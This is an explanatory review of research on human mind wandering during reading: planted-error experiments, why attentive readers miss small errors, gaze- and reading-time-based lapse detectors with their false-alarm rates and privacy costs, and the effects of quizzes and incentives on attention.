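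In *Mind wandering may both promote and impair learning*, Soemer, Gericke and Schiefele (2023) tested this idea with 200 students. The students first described their mind wandering in daily life. About a week later, they read six texts of around 1,000 words each on meteorology and finance, answering probes as they read and comprehension questions after each text. The researchers distinguished "positive-constructive" mind wandering, which earlier work associates with planning and creativity, from a "poor-attention" kind, in which people are easily distracted.

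Students with the poor-attention habit reported more thoughts unrelated to the text. Some forms of the positive-constructive habit were associated with more thoughts about the text, such as examples, analogies and links to what the reader already knew. These thoughts help comprehension, so they aren't lapses in attention. The benefit comes from a habit of generating ideas, and these results don't suggest that unrelated thoughts improve comprehension.

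In the meta-analysis, scores on questionnaires about mind wandering in daily life had almost no link with comprehension. This may be because a person who is easily distracted can get the same score as one who enjoys following up ideas. An employer who used such a questionnaire to screen document checkers could reject people who read well.

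## Errors and gibberish that go unnoticed

Researchers can detect lapses of attention by planting errors in a text. Someone who is following a story should stop at a sentence that makes no sense, so a reader who continues straight past it has probably stopped paying attention. This method detects lapses during reading, whereas a comprehension test shows what readers missed only after they have finished. It also doesn't rely on readers' own accounts of what they were thinking, as a thought probe does.

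### Stories that turn into gibberish

In the earliest gibberish experiment that reviewers cite, from 2007, Schooler, Smallwood, McSpadden and Reichle had readers try to notice when a text switched to gibberish. Readers' failures to notice were associated with probe-caught lapses, according to *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering* (Mooneyham and Schooler, 2013), which describes the experiment second-hand, citing Smallwood, Fishman and Schooler's *Counting the cost of an absent mind* (2007). Mooneyham and Schooler take this as a sign that mind wandering stops people from combining words into propositions, but they don't report how often readers missed the gibberish.

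Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015), in *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*, had students read a children's story one word at a time. At 28 points, the researchers swapped nouns between sentences, so that the boys in the story "needed box to go to the money". The sentences stayed grammatical but made no sense. The gibberish continued until the student pressed a key to report it, or for five sentences at most.

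The average student missed 1.5 of the 28 passages, or about 5%, and noticed the others after about 1.6 sentences. Four of the 106 students accounted for roughly a quarter of all the missed passages. The 5% figure is low partly because a passage counted as missed only if the student read five nonsensical sentences in a row without noticing, whereas someone checking a document usually gets only one chance to catch a faulty sentence.

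The students' answers to 12 thought probes are harder to interpret. In the control group, students who missed more gibberish reported fewer lapses when probed (a correlation of −0.58), but the method depends on the opposite relationship. Zedelius and colleagues do not explain this result. They may have scored the probes in reverse, since students with higher probe scores also understood the story better and caught themselves mind wandering less often. In the other three groups, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

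Zanesco, King and colleagues (2016), in *Meditation Training Influences Mind Wandering and Mindless Reading*, used a similar task with experienced meditators before and after long retreats. This time the gibberish continued until the reader noticed it, so the researchers measured how many words people read first:

| Group | Words read before noticing | Off task when probed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month retreat | 4.8 before, 3.7 after | 7% before, 4% after |
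| One-month retreat | 3.6 before, 3.2 after | 15% before, 6% after |
| Comparison group without a retreat | 5.1 at first, 5.3 later | 14% at first, 12% later |

These readers noticed gibberish within a few words. Some delay is unavoidable, because a reader needs part of a sentence to tell that it makes no sense. False alarms also became less common over the three-month retreat, so they had not simply become quicker to press the key.

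Readers who reported more lapses were not consistently slower to notice gibberish. The correlation was 0.20 before the three-month retreat and 0.03 after it, but 0.45 after the one-month retreat. These figures are very imprecise because each person had only about nine probes and readers reported few lapses. They are too weak to show that missed gibberish and reported mind wandering measure the same thing.

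### Errors at five levels

Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012), in *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*, planted several kinds of error to find out how much of the reading process fails during a lapse. Thirty German high school students read 50 stories from elementary school textbooks, about 17,500 words in total. Each student came across 48 errors, about one every four and a half pages.

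The researchers wanted the students' minds to wander, so they advertised the study as "relaxed reading" and seated the students in an easy chair with a footstool. They chose very simple stories so that nobody would miss an error because the text was too hard. Reading took 2 hours 45 minutes on average. The students knew the text would sometimes stop making sense and had seen examples. They pressed a key when they noticed an error.

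Readers missed 39% of the errors in the first 25 stories and 44% in the rest. They also pressed the key after 7% of the correct control sentences in the first 25 stories and 3% in the rest.

Schad and colleagues compare the kinds of error by *sensitivity* rather than by percentage missed. Sensitivity, written d′, takes false alarms into account:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of errors that readers report, and F is the share of correct sentences that they wrongly report. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reader who pressed the key at random would score zero. Overall sensitivity was 1.90 in the first half and 2.15 in the second. Gibberish was the hardest kind of error to notice in both halves, so the table shows how far sensitivity to each other kind exceeded it:

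| Kind of error | Example | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | "The wall was begrothed from big worked stones" | Not used | 1.04 |
| Misplaced word | "The wall worked was made from big stones" | Not used | 0.58 |
| Conflict with common knowledge | Someone plans to buy hamsters for the school bathroom | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| Conflict with the sentence before | A boy welcomes the guests, then never welcomes them | 0.31 | Not used |
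| Gibberish | "On all classmates, he congratulates his birthdays and the teacher" | 0 | 0 |

A gap of one unit is large. At the same rate of false alarms, one reader could catch 70% of errors while another catches about 32%.

Schad and colleagues made the invented words unlike any real word that could fit the sentence, because an attentive reader may mentally correct a misspelling without noticing it. The results therefore don't show how often readers miss ordinary typing errors.

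### Weak and deep inattention

Schad and colleagues accept that *deep* inattention, as they call it, follows Smallwood's cascade model, in which trouble processing words leads to trouble understanding the text. They also propose a *weak* kind, in which readers recognise the words normally but don't combine them into a meaning. A weakly inattentive reader would notice a non-word such as "begrothed" but miss a nonsensical statement, such as one about a boy congratulating his birthdays, while a deeply inattentive reader would miss both.

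The differences in sensitivity fit this idea, but they would also fit a simpler theory in which attention is either on or off. A reader whose attention switches on and off needs only a moment of it to notice an invented word, but must follow two sentences in a row to notice a contradiction.

To choose between the theories, the researchers examined eye movements over the 10 to 20 words before each error. Readers normally look longer at the last word of a phrase or sentence, which suggests that they are putting its meaning together. This *wrap-up effect* was weaker before every kind of missed error. Readers also gave long, rare words less extra time than usual before they missed an invented word, but almost as much as usual before they missed gibberish or a contradiction. The theory that inattention can be weak or deep predicts this pattern, whereas the on/off theory predicts the same loss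 of responsiveness to the text before any missed error.

The students showed signs of deep inattention only in the second half, after reading 25 children's stories. This fits the rise in mind wandering over time, although the two halves also contained different kinds of error.

The evidence for two depths of inattention is suggestive but not strong. In the main analysis, the difference in the wrap-up effect between missed and noticed errors fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between kinds of error in how readers responded to long, rare words was also borderline. For short words, the effect of rarity was slightly larger before missed errors. However, Schad (2012) reports in the thesis *Mindless Reading and Eye Movements* that pupil-size measurements in the same task also support different levels of inattention.

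### A warning five seconds ahead

Schad and colleagues then tested whether a reader's gaze on a single word could predict a missed error. They looked at long words, of ten or more letters, that came shortly before an invented word in the second half. The table shows the estimated chance that the reader would go on to miss the invented word:

| Long word | Looked at for under 500 ms | Looked at for 500 ms or more |
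|---|---|---|
| Rare | 60% | 33% |
| Common | 42% | 63% |

Readers were more likely to miss the error when they passed quickly over a rare word or lingered on a common one. How long they looked did not by itself predict a miss.

These predictions were right 68% of the time with the best of several cut-offs. Always predicting that readers would notice an error would have been right for 56% of all errors in the second half, and probably for a higher share of the invented words, which were the easiest to notice. The predictions were therefore only modestly better than that simple guess.

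The long words came an average of 13.4 words before the error, and readers spent about 356 milliseconds on each word, which gives a warning of 4.8 seconds. That figure depends on where in the text the researchers looked, so it does not measure how long lapses last or how early anyone could detect them.

### Two ways to miss an error

In this experiment, a reader who missed an error counted as reading mindlessly. Schad and colleagues did not ask the students what they had been thinking about, so they could not check this measure against self-reports. They point out that a miss rate of about 40% is similar to estimates of how much people's minds wander in everyday life. But the two rates should match only if readers miss every error during a lapse and none when they are paying attention.

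A simple formula separates the two ways to miss an error:

P(miss) = p × m_off + (1 − p) × m_on

- P(miss) is the overall chance that a reader misses an error.
- p is the share of reading time that the reader spends off task.
- m_off is the chance of missing the error while off task.
- m_on is the chance of missing it while on task.

The first product covers misses during lapses, and the second covers misses by readers who were paying attention. The formula assumes that errors fall at random moments, so p is also the chance the reader is off task when they reach an error.

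Very different readers can produce the same miss rate. Schad's 44% would result if students were off task 44% of the time, always missed errors during lapses and never missed them otherwise. It would also result if they were off task only 25% of the time, missed 80% of errors during lapses and missed 32% while attentive:

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44

In the second case, lapses account for 0.20 of the 0.44, so more than half of the missed errors would come from attentive readers. A single missed error therefore doesn't prove that attention had lapsed, unless researchers know that attentive readers rarely miss that error.

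About one in eight of Schad's errors was noticed by fewer than 30% of the students. It is unlikely that all the others were thinking of something else at the same spot, so some attentive readers probably missed them too. The researchers left these errors out of the eye-movement analysis, but the overall miss rates appear to include them.

Schad and colleagues acknowledge that readers may miss errors for reasons unrelated to mind wandering. Readers differ in ability and strategy, although the statistical analysis accounted for these differences. A reader might also forget the instruction to report errors, though the researchers suggest that this forgetting may itself result from absent-mindedness.

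Noticing an error is also uncertain evidence that a reader was paying attention. If weak inattention exists, a reader can notice an invented word without having followed the paragraph around it. An odd word might also catch the reader's attention and end a lapse.

Many errors that matter at work are easy to miss even when the reader is paying attention (m_on is high). If a report gives last year's sales as 4.2 million instead of 2.4 million, a reader who doesn't know the right figure can concentrate fully and still miss the mistake.

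### Errors that attentive readers miss

The best evidence that attentive readers miss errors comes from much smaller slips than Schad's. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, review experiments in which people read one sentence at a time. After sentences that might contain an error, a question asked whether anything had been wrong. Readers had little time to drift and a good reason to look for mistakes, but they still missed many:

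| Error | Example | Readers who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | "Amanda jumped off the the swing" | 46% |
| Missing "the" | "Amanda jumped off swing" | 67% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | "The boy on sat the school bus" | About 86% |
| Repeated noun | "Amanda jumped off the swing swing" | About 90% |

Mind wandering cannot easily explain why readers miss a repeated "the" more often than a repeated noun. In one experiment, the same people read both kinds of sentence, so their minds should have wandered equally often during each. They missed 54% of the repeated "the"s but only 10% of the repeated nouns. If a lapse hides both errors equally well, lapses can account for at most 10 of those 54 percentage points, and most of the missed "the"s would have occurred while readers were paying attention.

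Skipping words only partly explained why readers missed errors. Even when they looked directly at both copies of "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. They also didn't read faster than usual when they missed an error. Slower readers caught somewhat more of the swapped words, but in a small study, 7- and 8-year-olds who read slowly and skipped few words noticed only 18% of repeated "the"s.

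Huang and Staub found that readers slowed down at a repeated "the" or a pair of swapped words when they noticed the error. When readers missed it, their eye movements showed no detectable disruption.

Huang and Staub favour an explanation called *rational inference*. Readers know that writers make slips and that their own eyes sometimes mislead them, so they settle on the sentence that the writer most probably intended. In the notation of probability:

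P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

A sentence is more likely to be the intended one if the writer was likely to mean it and if it could easily have ended up looking like the one on the page. "Jumped off the swing" is a very likely phrase. A second "the" could easily come from a typing slip or from the reader seeing one "the" twice, so the reader discounts it, but a second "swing" is harder to attribute to either mistake.

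This theory is hard to reconcile with the eye movements, because readers who first see an error and then correct it might be expected to pause. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two recognised words in mind before fitting either into the sentence. A reader could then put "on" and "sat" in the sensible order without the sentence ever failing to make sense.

A rival theory proposes that readers overlook swapped words because they recognise several words at once and may register them in the wrong order. The theory is less able to explain why readers overlook a missing "the", because that error doesn't change the order of the other words.

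Huang and Staub accept that mind wandering may cause some missed errors, but note that the errors in Schad's study were much more conspicuous than the ones they tested. Few attentive readers would mentally correct a sentence about hamsters for the school bathroom. The two sets of results are compatible if lapses of attention cause most misses of glaring errors and inference causes most misses of small ones. A doubled "the" left in a report is therefore almost no evidence that its checker was inattentive, while an absurd sentence is fairly good evidence.

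### How to tell the explanations apart

Normal eye movements at a missed error don't show whether the reader silently corrected the sentence or was thinking about something else, because the reader would have no reason to pause in either case.

The way people read the words before an error better indicates why they missed it. If a lapse of attention caused the miss, they should already have been responding less to rare words and the ends of sentences, as Schad's students did, whereas if inference caused it, they should have been reading normally. To test this, researchers would need to plant both small and glaring errors in the same long text, because the small ones have mostly appeared in isolated sentences.

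Asking readers what the sentence meant could also help. Someone who mentally corrected "The boy on sat the school bus" should be able to say where the boy sat, while someone whose mind was elsewhere often could not. Researchers could combine this question with a thought probe straight after the sentence and calculate separate miss rates for readers who say they were on task and off task. These rates would directly estimate m_on and m_off, but with the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

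Huang and Staub propose recording brain activity along with eye movements. A brain response to a missed error would suggest that the brain had registered the problem without the reader becoming aware of it. Wen and colleagues recorded brain activity in an experiment on swapped words, but they analysed only the sentences that people had correctly rejected. The relevant recordings are from the sentences people wrongly accepted.

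## Detecting lapses automatically and intervening

Planted errors alter the document and thought probes keep interrupting the reader, so both are little help to someone reading a real contract. Researchers have therefore built detectors, programs that estimate from a person's behaviour whether their mind is wandering, and have used them to trigger help during reading.

*Zone out no more* (D'Mello, Mills and colleagues, 2017) describes GazeTutor, a biology tutoring program that treated learners as inattentive if they looked away from the lesson for five seconds. This simple rule would miss mindless readers, whose eyes stay on the text, so researchers usually combine many weak signs of inattention.

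### How to build a detector

Faber, Bixler and D'Mello (2017), in *An automated behavioral measure of mind wandering during computerized reading*, built a detector from the gaze of 132 students in the two-key experiment by Kopp and colleagues. The students read part of an 1890 book about soap bubbles, spread over 57 screens. The work had five steps:

1. An eye tracker recorded where each student was looking, 60 or 120 times a second, along with the size of their pupils.
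2. The researchers cut out a window of 4 to 12 seconds before each report of a lapse. They discarded the last three seconds, when students were probably looking for the key. On pages without a report, the window ended 16.7 seconds in, the average time at which reports came.
3. For each window they calculated 62 *features*, such as the typical length of a fixation and the number of saccades. None depends on which word the student was looking at, so the method doesn't need a very precise tracker.
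4. They trained a *classifier*, a program that weighs the features to separate windows before reports from the rest. The best one used the same kind of formula as the growth curves for mind wandering over time, with 24 gaze features in place of minutes.
5. They tested it on new people, by training it on 131 students, applying it to the one left out, and repeating this for every student.

Without the last step, a classifier could pick up the habits of particular readers and look much better than it would on a stranger.

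The detector was only modestly better than chance on single windows. Given one window from before a report and one from a page without a report, it rated the first as more likely to be a lapse 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.64. Faber and colleagues chose this version from 1,170 candidates based on its results on the same students, so it would probably do slightly worse on new students.

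### Rating readers instead of pages

The detector looks more useful for estimating how much each reader's mind wandered overall. Its estimates correlated at 0.40 with the students' own reports. They also correlated more strongly than the reports did with scores on a comprehension test (−0.374 against −0.208), although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

These figures depend on the 44% of pages that the detector could not analyse because the eye tracker lost track of the student's gaze, the window was too short or a feature was missing. Faber and colleagues filled the gaps by assigning lapses at random, at the rate students had reported on other pages with the same problem. That rate was 24% when gaze data were missing, 56% when the reading time was too short and 71% when both problems occurred.

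| Correlation | Pages with enough data | All pages |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and self-reports | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Detector and comprehension | −0.13 | −0.37 |
| Self-reports and comprehension | −0.20 | −0.21 |

Much of the link with comprehension therefore seems to come from students who hurried through pages or whose gaze the tracker lost. Hurrying is a reasonable sign of inattention, but detecting it doesn't require an eye tracker.

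The self-reports may also have influenced the estimates directly, which would inflate the correlation of 0.40. A report in the first seven seconds of a page left less than four seconds of usable data, so some pages probably counted as too short because the student had reported a lapse there.

The detector was also trained only on lapses that readers noticed. Faber and colleagues expect unnoticed lapses to produce similar eye movements, but they leave open whether the detector can pick up brief or shallow ones.

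### Reading times, faces and brain recordings

Some detectors use only reading time. Franklin, Smallwood and Schooler (2011), in *Catching the mind in flight*, showed people a Sherlock Holmes story one word at a time and timed their key presses. If a reader took less than 0.55 times their usual time over ten words, many of them long or unfamiliar, the program predicted a lapse. If they took 1.3 to 1.75 times their usual time, it predicted attention. It sent a probe in both cases.

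The predictions matched 72% of the answers from 28 readers, against 49% expected by chance. This result covers only hard passages that people read unusually fast or slowly, and it leaves out answers in the middle of the five-point scale, so accuracy over a whole text would probably be lower.

Mills and D'Mello (2015), in *Toward a Real-time (Day) Dreamcatcher*, used more natural displays of a sentence or a paragraph at a time. Their detector combined reading time with features of the text, including the mismatch between a reader's pace and the text's difficulty. Across 318 people, it had an AUC of 0.61, close to that of the eye-tracking detector. Accuracy is a poor guide when most moments are attentive. The detector classified 63% of moments correctly, but a program that always predicted attention would have been right 69% of the time and caught no lapses.

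It is hard to tell from a reader's face whether their mind is wandering. D'Mello and Mills describe a test in which nine untrained people watched ten-second clips of readers and judged whether the readers' minds were wandering. They were right 57% of the time, and an algorithm was right 58% of the time. Since a third of the clips showed lapses, calling every reader attentive would have been right about 67% of the time.

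Cheaper eye trackers have worked outside the laboratory. D'Mello and colleagues report a study by Hutt and others of 135 high-school students who used a biology tutoring program in their classroom. On students whose data had played no part in training, the detector had an *F1 score* of 0.59, against 0.24 for chance. F1 combines the share of lapses a detector finds (R) with the share of its alarms that are real (P):

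F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*Mind Wandering in a Multimodal Reading Setting* reports much higher F1 scores for new readers, with 0.80 from eye movements, 0.78 from the skin's electrical activity and 0.83 from both. But F1 depends heavily on how common lapses are, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. A detector that flagged every window as a lapse would score 0.46 if 30% of windows contained lapses and 0.75 if 60% did.

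*Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 studies and warns that several trained and tested their detectors on the same people, which can inflate accuracy. For example, detectors using one set of scalp-electrode (EEG) recordings from university lectures did well when trained and tested on the same person, but poorly when tested on other people. *Detection of mind wandering using EEG* (Dong, Mills and colleagues, 2021) reports successful detection across people, but its participants were listening for target sounds, not reading.

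Webcams are more likely to be used in homes and offices, though Bodonhelyi and colleagues note that webcam tracking is usually less accurate. They describe a 2025 study by Jaiyeola and others that tracked readers' gaze by webcam and found that detectors worked better when tailored to the individual. Tailoring is less practical, however, because each reader must first report their own lapses.

### Why half the alarms can be false

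Suppose a detector checks 1,000 windows and the reader's mind is wandering in 300 of them. The detector flags 70% of the lapses (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 70% of the attentive windows unflagged (its *specificity*).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind wandering | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Attentive | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Half of the 420 alarms are false, because attentive windows are so much more common. In general, if p is the share of windows that are off task:

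share of alarms that are real = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Real detectors are close to this example. The one that D'Mello and colleagues used to trigger questions had a sensitivity of 71.5% and a specificity of 65.4%, and readers reported lapses on 32% of pages. By the formula, 49% of its alarms would be real. The figure is 43% for the reading-time detector of Mills and D'Mello. Some of the "false" alarms may be lapses that readers failed to notice or report, but nobody knows how many.

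Careful readers would get the most false alarms. If someone's mind wandered in only 10% of windows, the detector in the example would raise 70 real alarms and 270 false ones.

An unreliable alarm can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. A checker who reread all the flagged windows would go over 42% of the document again and revisit 70% of the passages they had missed, compared with 42% of those passages if they reread the same amount at random.

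### Questions triggered by gaze

D'Mello and colleagues tested such an alarm with 104 students and the soap-bubble text. Each time a student in the first group turned a page, the detector estimated the probability of a lapse, and the software asked a multiple-choice question about a fact on that page with roughly that probability. After a wrong answer, the software encouraged the student to reread the page and then asked a second question. It interrupted each student on at most 19 pages.

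The researchers paired each of these 52 students with a *yoked control*, another student who got questions on the same pages regardless of their own gaze. Both groups had equal practice and interruption, so any difference between them should come from matching the questions to a reader's own apparent lapses. The design cannot show whether the system works better than uninterrupted reading.

Matching the questions to lapses brought no overall gain. On test questions that had not come up during reading, the first group scored 57.6% and the controls 58.1%. The researchers then split the pages by whether the detector had rated each member of a pair as more or less likely to be mind wandering:

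| Lapse rating, first group | Lapse rating, controls | Score, first group | Score, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| Low | High | 64.3% | 48.9% |
| High | Low | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| High | High | 52.2% | 51.5% |

Only the gap in the second row was statistically significant. Later papers report its size as *d* = 0.55, while the original reports 0.47. D'Mello and colleagues interpret the second row as showing the harm from an uncorrected lapse, and the small gap in the third as showing that well-timed questions undid that harm.

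The second row of the table compares readers who seemed attentive with readers who didn't. The attentive readers should score higher even if the questions did nothing, so this comparison can't show that the questions helped. It is still decent evidence that the detector measures something relevant to comprehension.

The case for repair depends on the gap in the third row, which has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if the scores within a pair are unrelated. The true loss could therefore be as large as the 15-point gap in the row above. The two gaps differ by about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points on the same assumption, so chance could easily explain the difference.

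Interviews also showed that some students had started to skim for keywords that might appear in a question, and that many scanned for the answer when they were supposed to be rereading.

### Prompts to explain the text

*Eye-Mind reader* (Mills, Gregg and colleagues, 2020) tried to discourage skimming by asking students for explanations instead of facts. It divided the same text into 15 sections and averaged the detector's estimates over each one, which makes them more reliable. When the average was high, the student was asked to explain part of the section, such as what the author said about when water runs through a sieve. Software compared the explanation with model answers, and if it was poor, the student had to reread the section and try again.

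The analysis covers 35 yoked pairs who took one test straight after reading and another a week later. In each cell, the first score belongs to the students whose own gaze triggered the prompts and the second to their controls:

| Test | All questions | Leaving out text before the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, same day | 68.7% / 69.8% | 70.6% / 73.1% |
| Inferences, same day | 47.2% / 47.6% | 48.4% / 47.1% |
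| Facts, a week later | 55.9% / 52.9% | 58.2% / 52.2% |
| Inferences, a week later | 43.6% / 39.4% | 44.9% / 38.9% |

The first group showed no gain on the same day. A week later, it was ahead by *d* = 0.35 on facts and 0.31 on inferences when the researchers excluded the 19% of questions about text that came before a pair's first prompt. With every question included, neither difference was significant.

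They had good reason to leave those questions out, since both members of a pair had read that text under identical conditions. But the published averages imply that the controls were roughly ten points ahead on the omitted fact questions a week later. The timing of the prompts can hardly have caused that gap, so chance can apparently produce differences larger than the six-point gains. Those gains were only just significant (p = 0.031 and 0.040), in a set of four tests.

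Mills and colleagues suggest that the benefit took a week to appear because memories need time to consolidate. They also found that rereading improved the first group's explanations more than the controls'. But if the prompts had caught lapses, the first group's initial explanations should have been worse than the controls', and they were about equally good. The detector's estimates also did not predict the quality of those initial explanations.

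An earlier thesis on the approach, *A Real-Time Mind Wandering Intervention during Reading* (Mills, 2016), included a second control group that got breaks in the same places but didn't have to explain anything. Students who got prompts when they seemed to lapse understood no more than those who only had breaks. They did outscore the controls who got badly timed prompts, particularly on parts of the text without a prompt, which is odd because a prompt would be expected to help most with the part where it appears.

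Gaze-triggered help is therefore feasible but unproven. Both experiments used the text on which the researchers had trained the detector, and neither produced a gain across all the test questions.

### The cost of being watched

A detector needs a continuous record of someone's eyes, face, skin or brain, and Bodonhelyi and colleagues regard collecting such data in one place as a serious privacy problem. As one remedy, they tested *federated learning*, in which each person's recordings stay on their own device and only updates to the model leave it. This protects the recordings, but an employer could still receive a score for how attentive each checker had been.

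Such scores would be unfair to many people because many alarms are false. Someone could also infer from them that a reader has symptoms of attention-deficit disorder, since people with these symptoms tend to report more lapses.

Detectors based on reading times need no camera, which makes them less intrusive but easier to use in secret. Any document viewer that logs page turns already collects most of the data they need. Students in the question experiment learned only afterwards that the software had been tracking their mind wandering. An ethics board may accept this for an hour in a laboratory, but few people would accept it at work.

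D'Mello and colleagues suggest marking passages for later study instead of interrupting readers. If the software showed the marks only to the reader and then deleted the recording, a checker could get most of the benefit without giving a manager anything to score.

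## Questions, tests and incentives that keep readers attentive

Some ways of keeping readers attentive don't depend on detecting their lapses. An employer could put questions between the sections of a document, pay people for attentive reading, train them beforehand, or offer breaks and a choice of text. These measures need no camera, but careful readers have to put up with them as often as everyone else.

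### Tests between sections

The best-known evidence for regular tests comes from video lectures. In *Interpolated memory tests reduce mind wandering and improve learning of online lectures* (Szpunar, Khan and Schacter, 2013), 48 Harvard undergraduates watched a 21-minute statistics lecture in four parts. After each of the first three parts, one group answered six questions about what they had just seen, another studied the same questions with the answers filled in, and a third did arithmetic. All three groups answered questions on the fourth part. One thought probe interrupted each part.

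| Activity between parts | Mind wandering | Slides with added notes | Score on the fourth part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 19% | 24% | 89% |
| Studying the answers | 39% | 9% | 65% |
| Arithmetic | 41% | 7% | 70% |

Szpunar and colleagues suggest that regular tests motivate students to concentrate on what comes next. Students can also learn from a test how little they have taken in, whereas if they just see the answer, they may assume they knew it. The researchers had told everyone that a quiz might follow any part, so a warning alone did not have the same effect as real quizzes.

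Tests roughly halved the rate of mind wandering, but the evidence is limited. Each group had 16 students who answered four probes each, so the rates of 19% with tests and 39% without represent 12 and 25 lapses out of 64 answers. A quarter of those answers came during the first part of the lecture, before anyone had taken a quiz. The tested students also took more notes, which may have kept their attention on the lecture.

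Later experiments found less consistent effects. *Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts* (Welhaf, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) reviews two that used a 40-minute lecture and 18 students per group. In one, tested students reported mind wandering at 21% of probes and students who restudied at 24%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the other, the rates were 3% and 15%. In that experiment, tested students also spent more time thinking about the lecture's subject in general, such as reflecting on an earlier point, which may have helped them learn.

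Welhaf and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, with 195 students who had never taken a statistics course. They stopped a 52-minute lecture five times, for either six questions or restudy, and did not allow notes. Students who took the tests reported mind wandering at 40% of probes, compared with 47% for those who restudied. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the true reduction could plausibly be from almost zero to about 14 percentage points. The tests did not improve scores at the end.

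The ban on notes may partly explain why the reduction was so much smaller than the original 20 points. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it, so seven points is the safer estimate for lectures. Tests may do more for learning than for attention. In *In-lecture quizzes improve online learning for university and community college students*, Ahn, Szpunar and colleagues (2025) compared quizzes with review slides among 703 students and found that quizzes improved learning.

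### Whether tests also help readers

D'Mello and Mills expected tests to reduce lapses during reading as well, but noted in 2021 that nobody had yet checked. The closest experiment since then is in Wong and Lim's *A mind-wandering account of the testing effect* (2022), where 120 people studied a lecture as a video, as a written transcript, or by alternating between the two. Some studied the material four times, while others studied it twice and tried to recall it after each time. Those who practised recall reported less mind wandering and remembered more a week later.

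This is encouraging, but the overall result combines readers with people who watched a lecture. The comparison also favours recall practice, because the group without it had to go through the same material twice as often, and people's minds wander more when they reread a text or rewatch a lecture. Changing the format helped that group too, but only while the format was new. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much recall practice would help someone reading a report once.

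Questions don't prevent lapses altogether. Students in Forrin's experiment answered questions after every passage, and their minds still wandered more as the session went on. The increase might have been larger without questions, but the experiment had no comparison group that read without them.

Other researchers have put questions into texts and measured comprehension rather than lapses of attention. In *The effects of embedded and elaborative interrogation questions on L2 reading comprehension*, Brantmeier, Callender and McDaniel gave 97 advanced learners of Spanish two passages from a social psychology textbook. Some learners read the passages with "what" or "why" questions inserted, and others read them without questions. The questions had no significant effect on recall or multiple-choice scores. People reading in a foreign language may have little attention to spare for extra questions,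 so native speakers could benefit more.

Questions can also come before a text, as a *pretest* that gives readers an idea of what to look for. In two lecture experiments that Welhaf and colleagues review, students who took a pretest before each part rated their attention higher than students who did not (67 versus 59 out of 100 in one experiment, and 67 versus 50 in the other). In their own experiment, everyone took a pretest, but only half the students got questions that matched the lecture. Both groups' minds wandered about equally often (roughly 43% and 45%), so knowing which topics would matter apparently did little to hold students' attention.

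Pretests can improve some kinds of learning from a text. *Interpolated pretesting can boost memory of related and distinct prose materials* (2024) reports that pretests between prose passages can improve memory. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, found that factual questions before a text helped people answer the same questions afterwards, but conceptual questions did not help them learn concepts. Similarly, someone checking a text with a list of questions might find the facts on the list but miss a flaw in the argument.

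### Raising the stakes

Employers may not make readers more attentive by telling them that a document is important. In a 2015 reading experiment, Mills and colleagues found that raising the stakes had no detectable effect on mind wandering, and they found no sign that it mattered more for difficult texts than for easy ones. The readers may not have cared about the stakes, which are usually low in a laboratory.

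Rewards may work better than warnings. In a thesis on attention during lectures, Pachai (2020) tested three types of reward and concluded that rewards can increase motivation. This seemed to affect intentional mind wandering more than spontaneous mind wandering. If reading works the same way, rewards would mostly prevent intentional lapses, which are less common than spontaneous ones.

### Paying readers to catch their own lapses

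An employer could pay readers for each lapse of attention they report, rather than for good performance, but the number of reports could then rise without any improvement in attention or self-awareness. Readers may start to count trivial thoughts as lapses, invent lapses, or let their minds wander on purpose.

In an experiment by Zedelius and colleagues, students read a children's story that sometimes turned into gibberish. The researchers told three of the four groups that an eye tracker could detect mind wandering, but the tracker was fake. Students in two of those groups could earn up to $5 extra, gaining a point for each report of mind wandering that the tracker supposedly confirmed and losing one for each false report. One of the paid groups was also promised points for catching more of its lapses before a probe did. The researchers told this group that they would adjust for total mind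 wandering, so students would gain nothing by drifting deliberately.

The 28 gibberish passages provided a separate check on attention. Students should have missed fewer of them if they had really become more attentive, and those who reported more lapses should have missed more if the reports were honest.

| Group | Gibberish passages missed | Correlation between self-caught lapses and missed gibberish |
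|---|---|---|
| No tracker, no bonus | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Fake tracker only | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Fake tracker, bonus for accuracy | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Fake tracker, bonus for accuracy and frequent self-catching | 1.65 | 0.53 |

Students with a bonus for accuracy caught about five more of their own lapses than students with neither tracker nor bonus, although the margin of error runs from almost zero to ten. The researchers had predicted that students paid for frequent self-catching would report the most lapses, but this group did not differ significantly from the other three combined. The groups did not differ significantly in how much gibberish they missed, so there is no sign that the money made anyone more attentive to the text.

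The higher correlations suggest that students reported their lapses more accurately when they believed in the tracker. Zedelius and colleagues suggest that the figure in the last row may be lower because students who were eager to report many lapses began to count more thoughts as lapses. With only 23 to 31 students per group, these differences are uncertain.

Zedelius and colleagues also argue that the extra reports reflect better awareness rather than more lapses, because probes caught fewer lapses in the accuracy group than in the group with neither tracker nor bonus. However, odd correlations in their data suggest that they scored the probes in reverse. If so, the accuracy group's minds wandered more, and the extra reports might reflect extra lapses.

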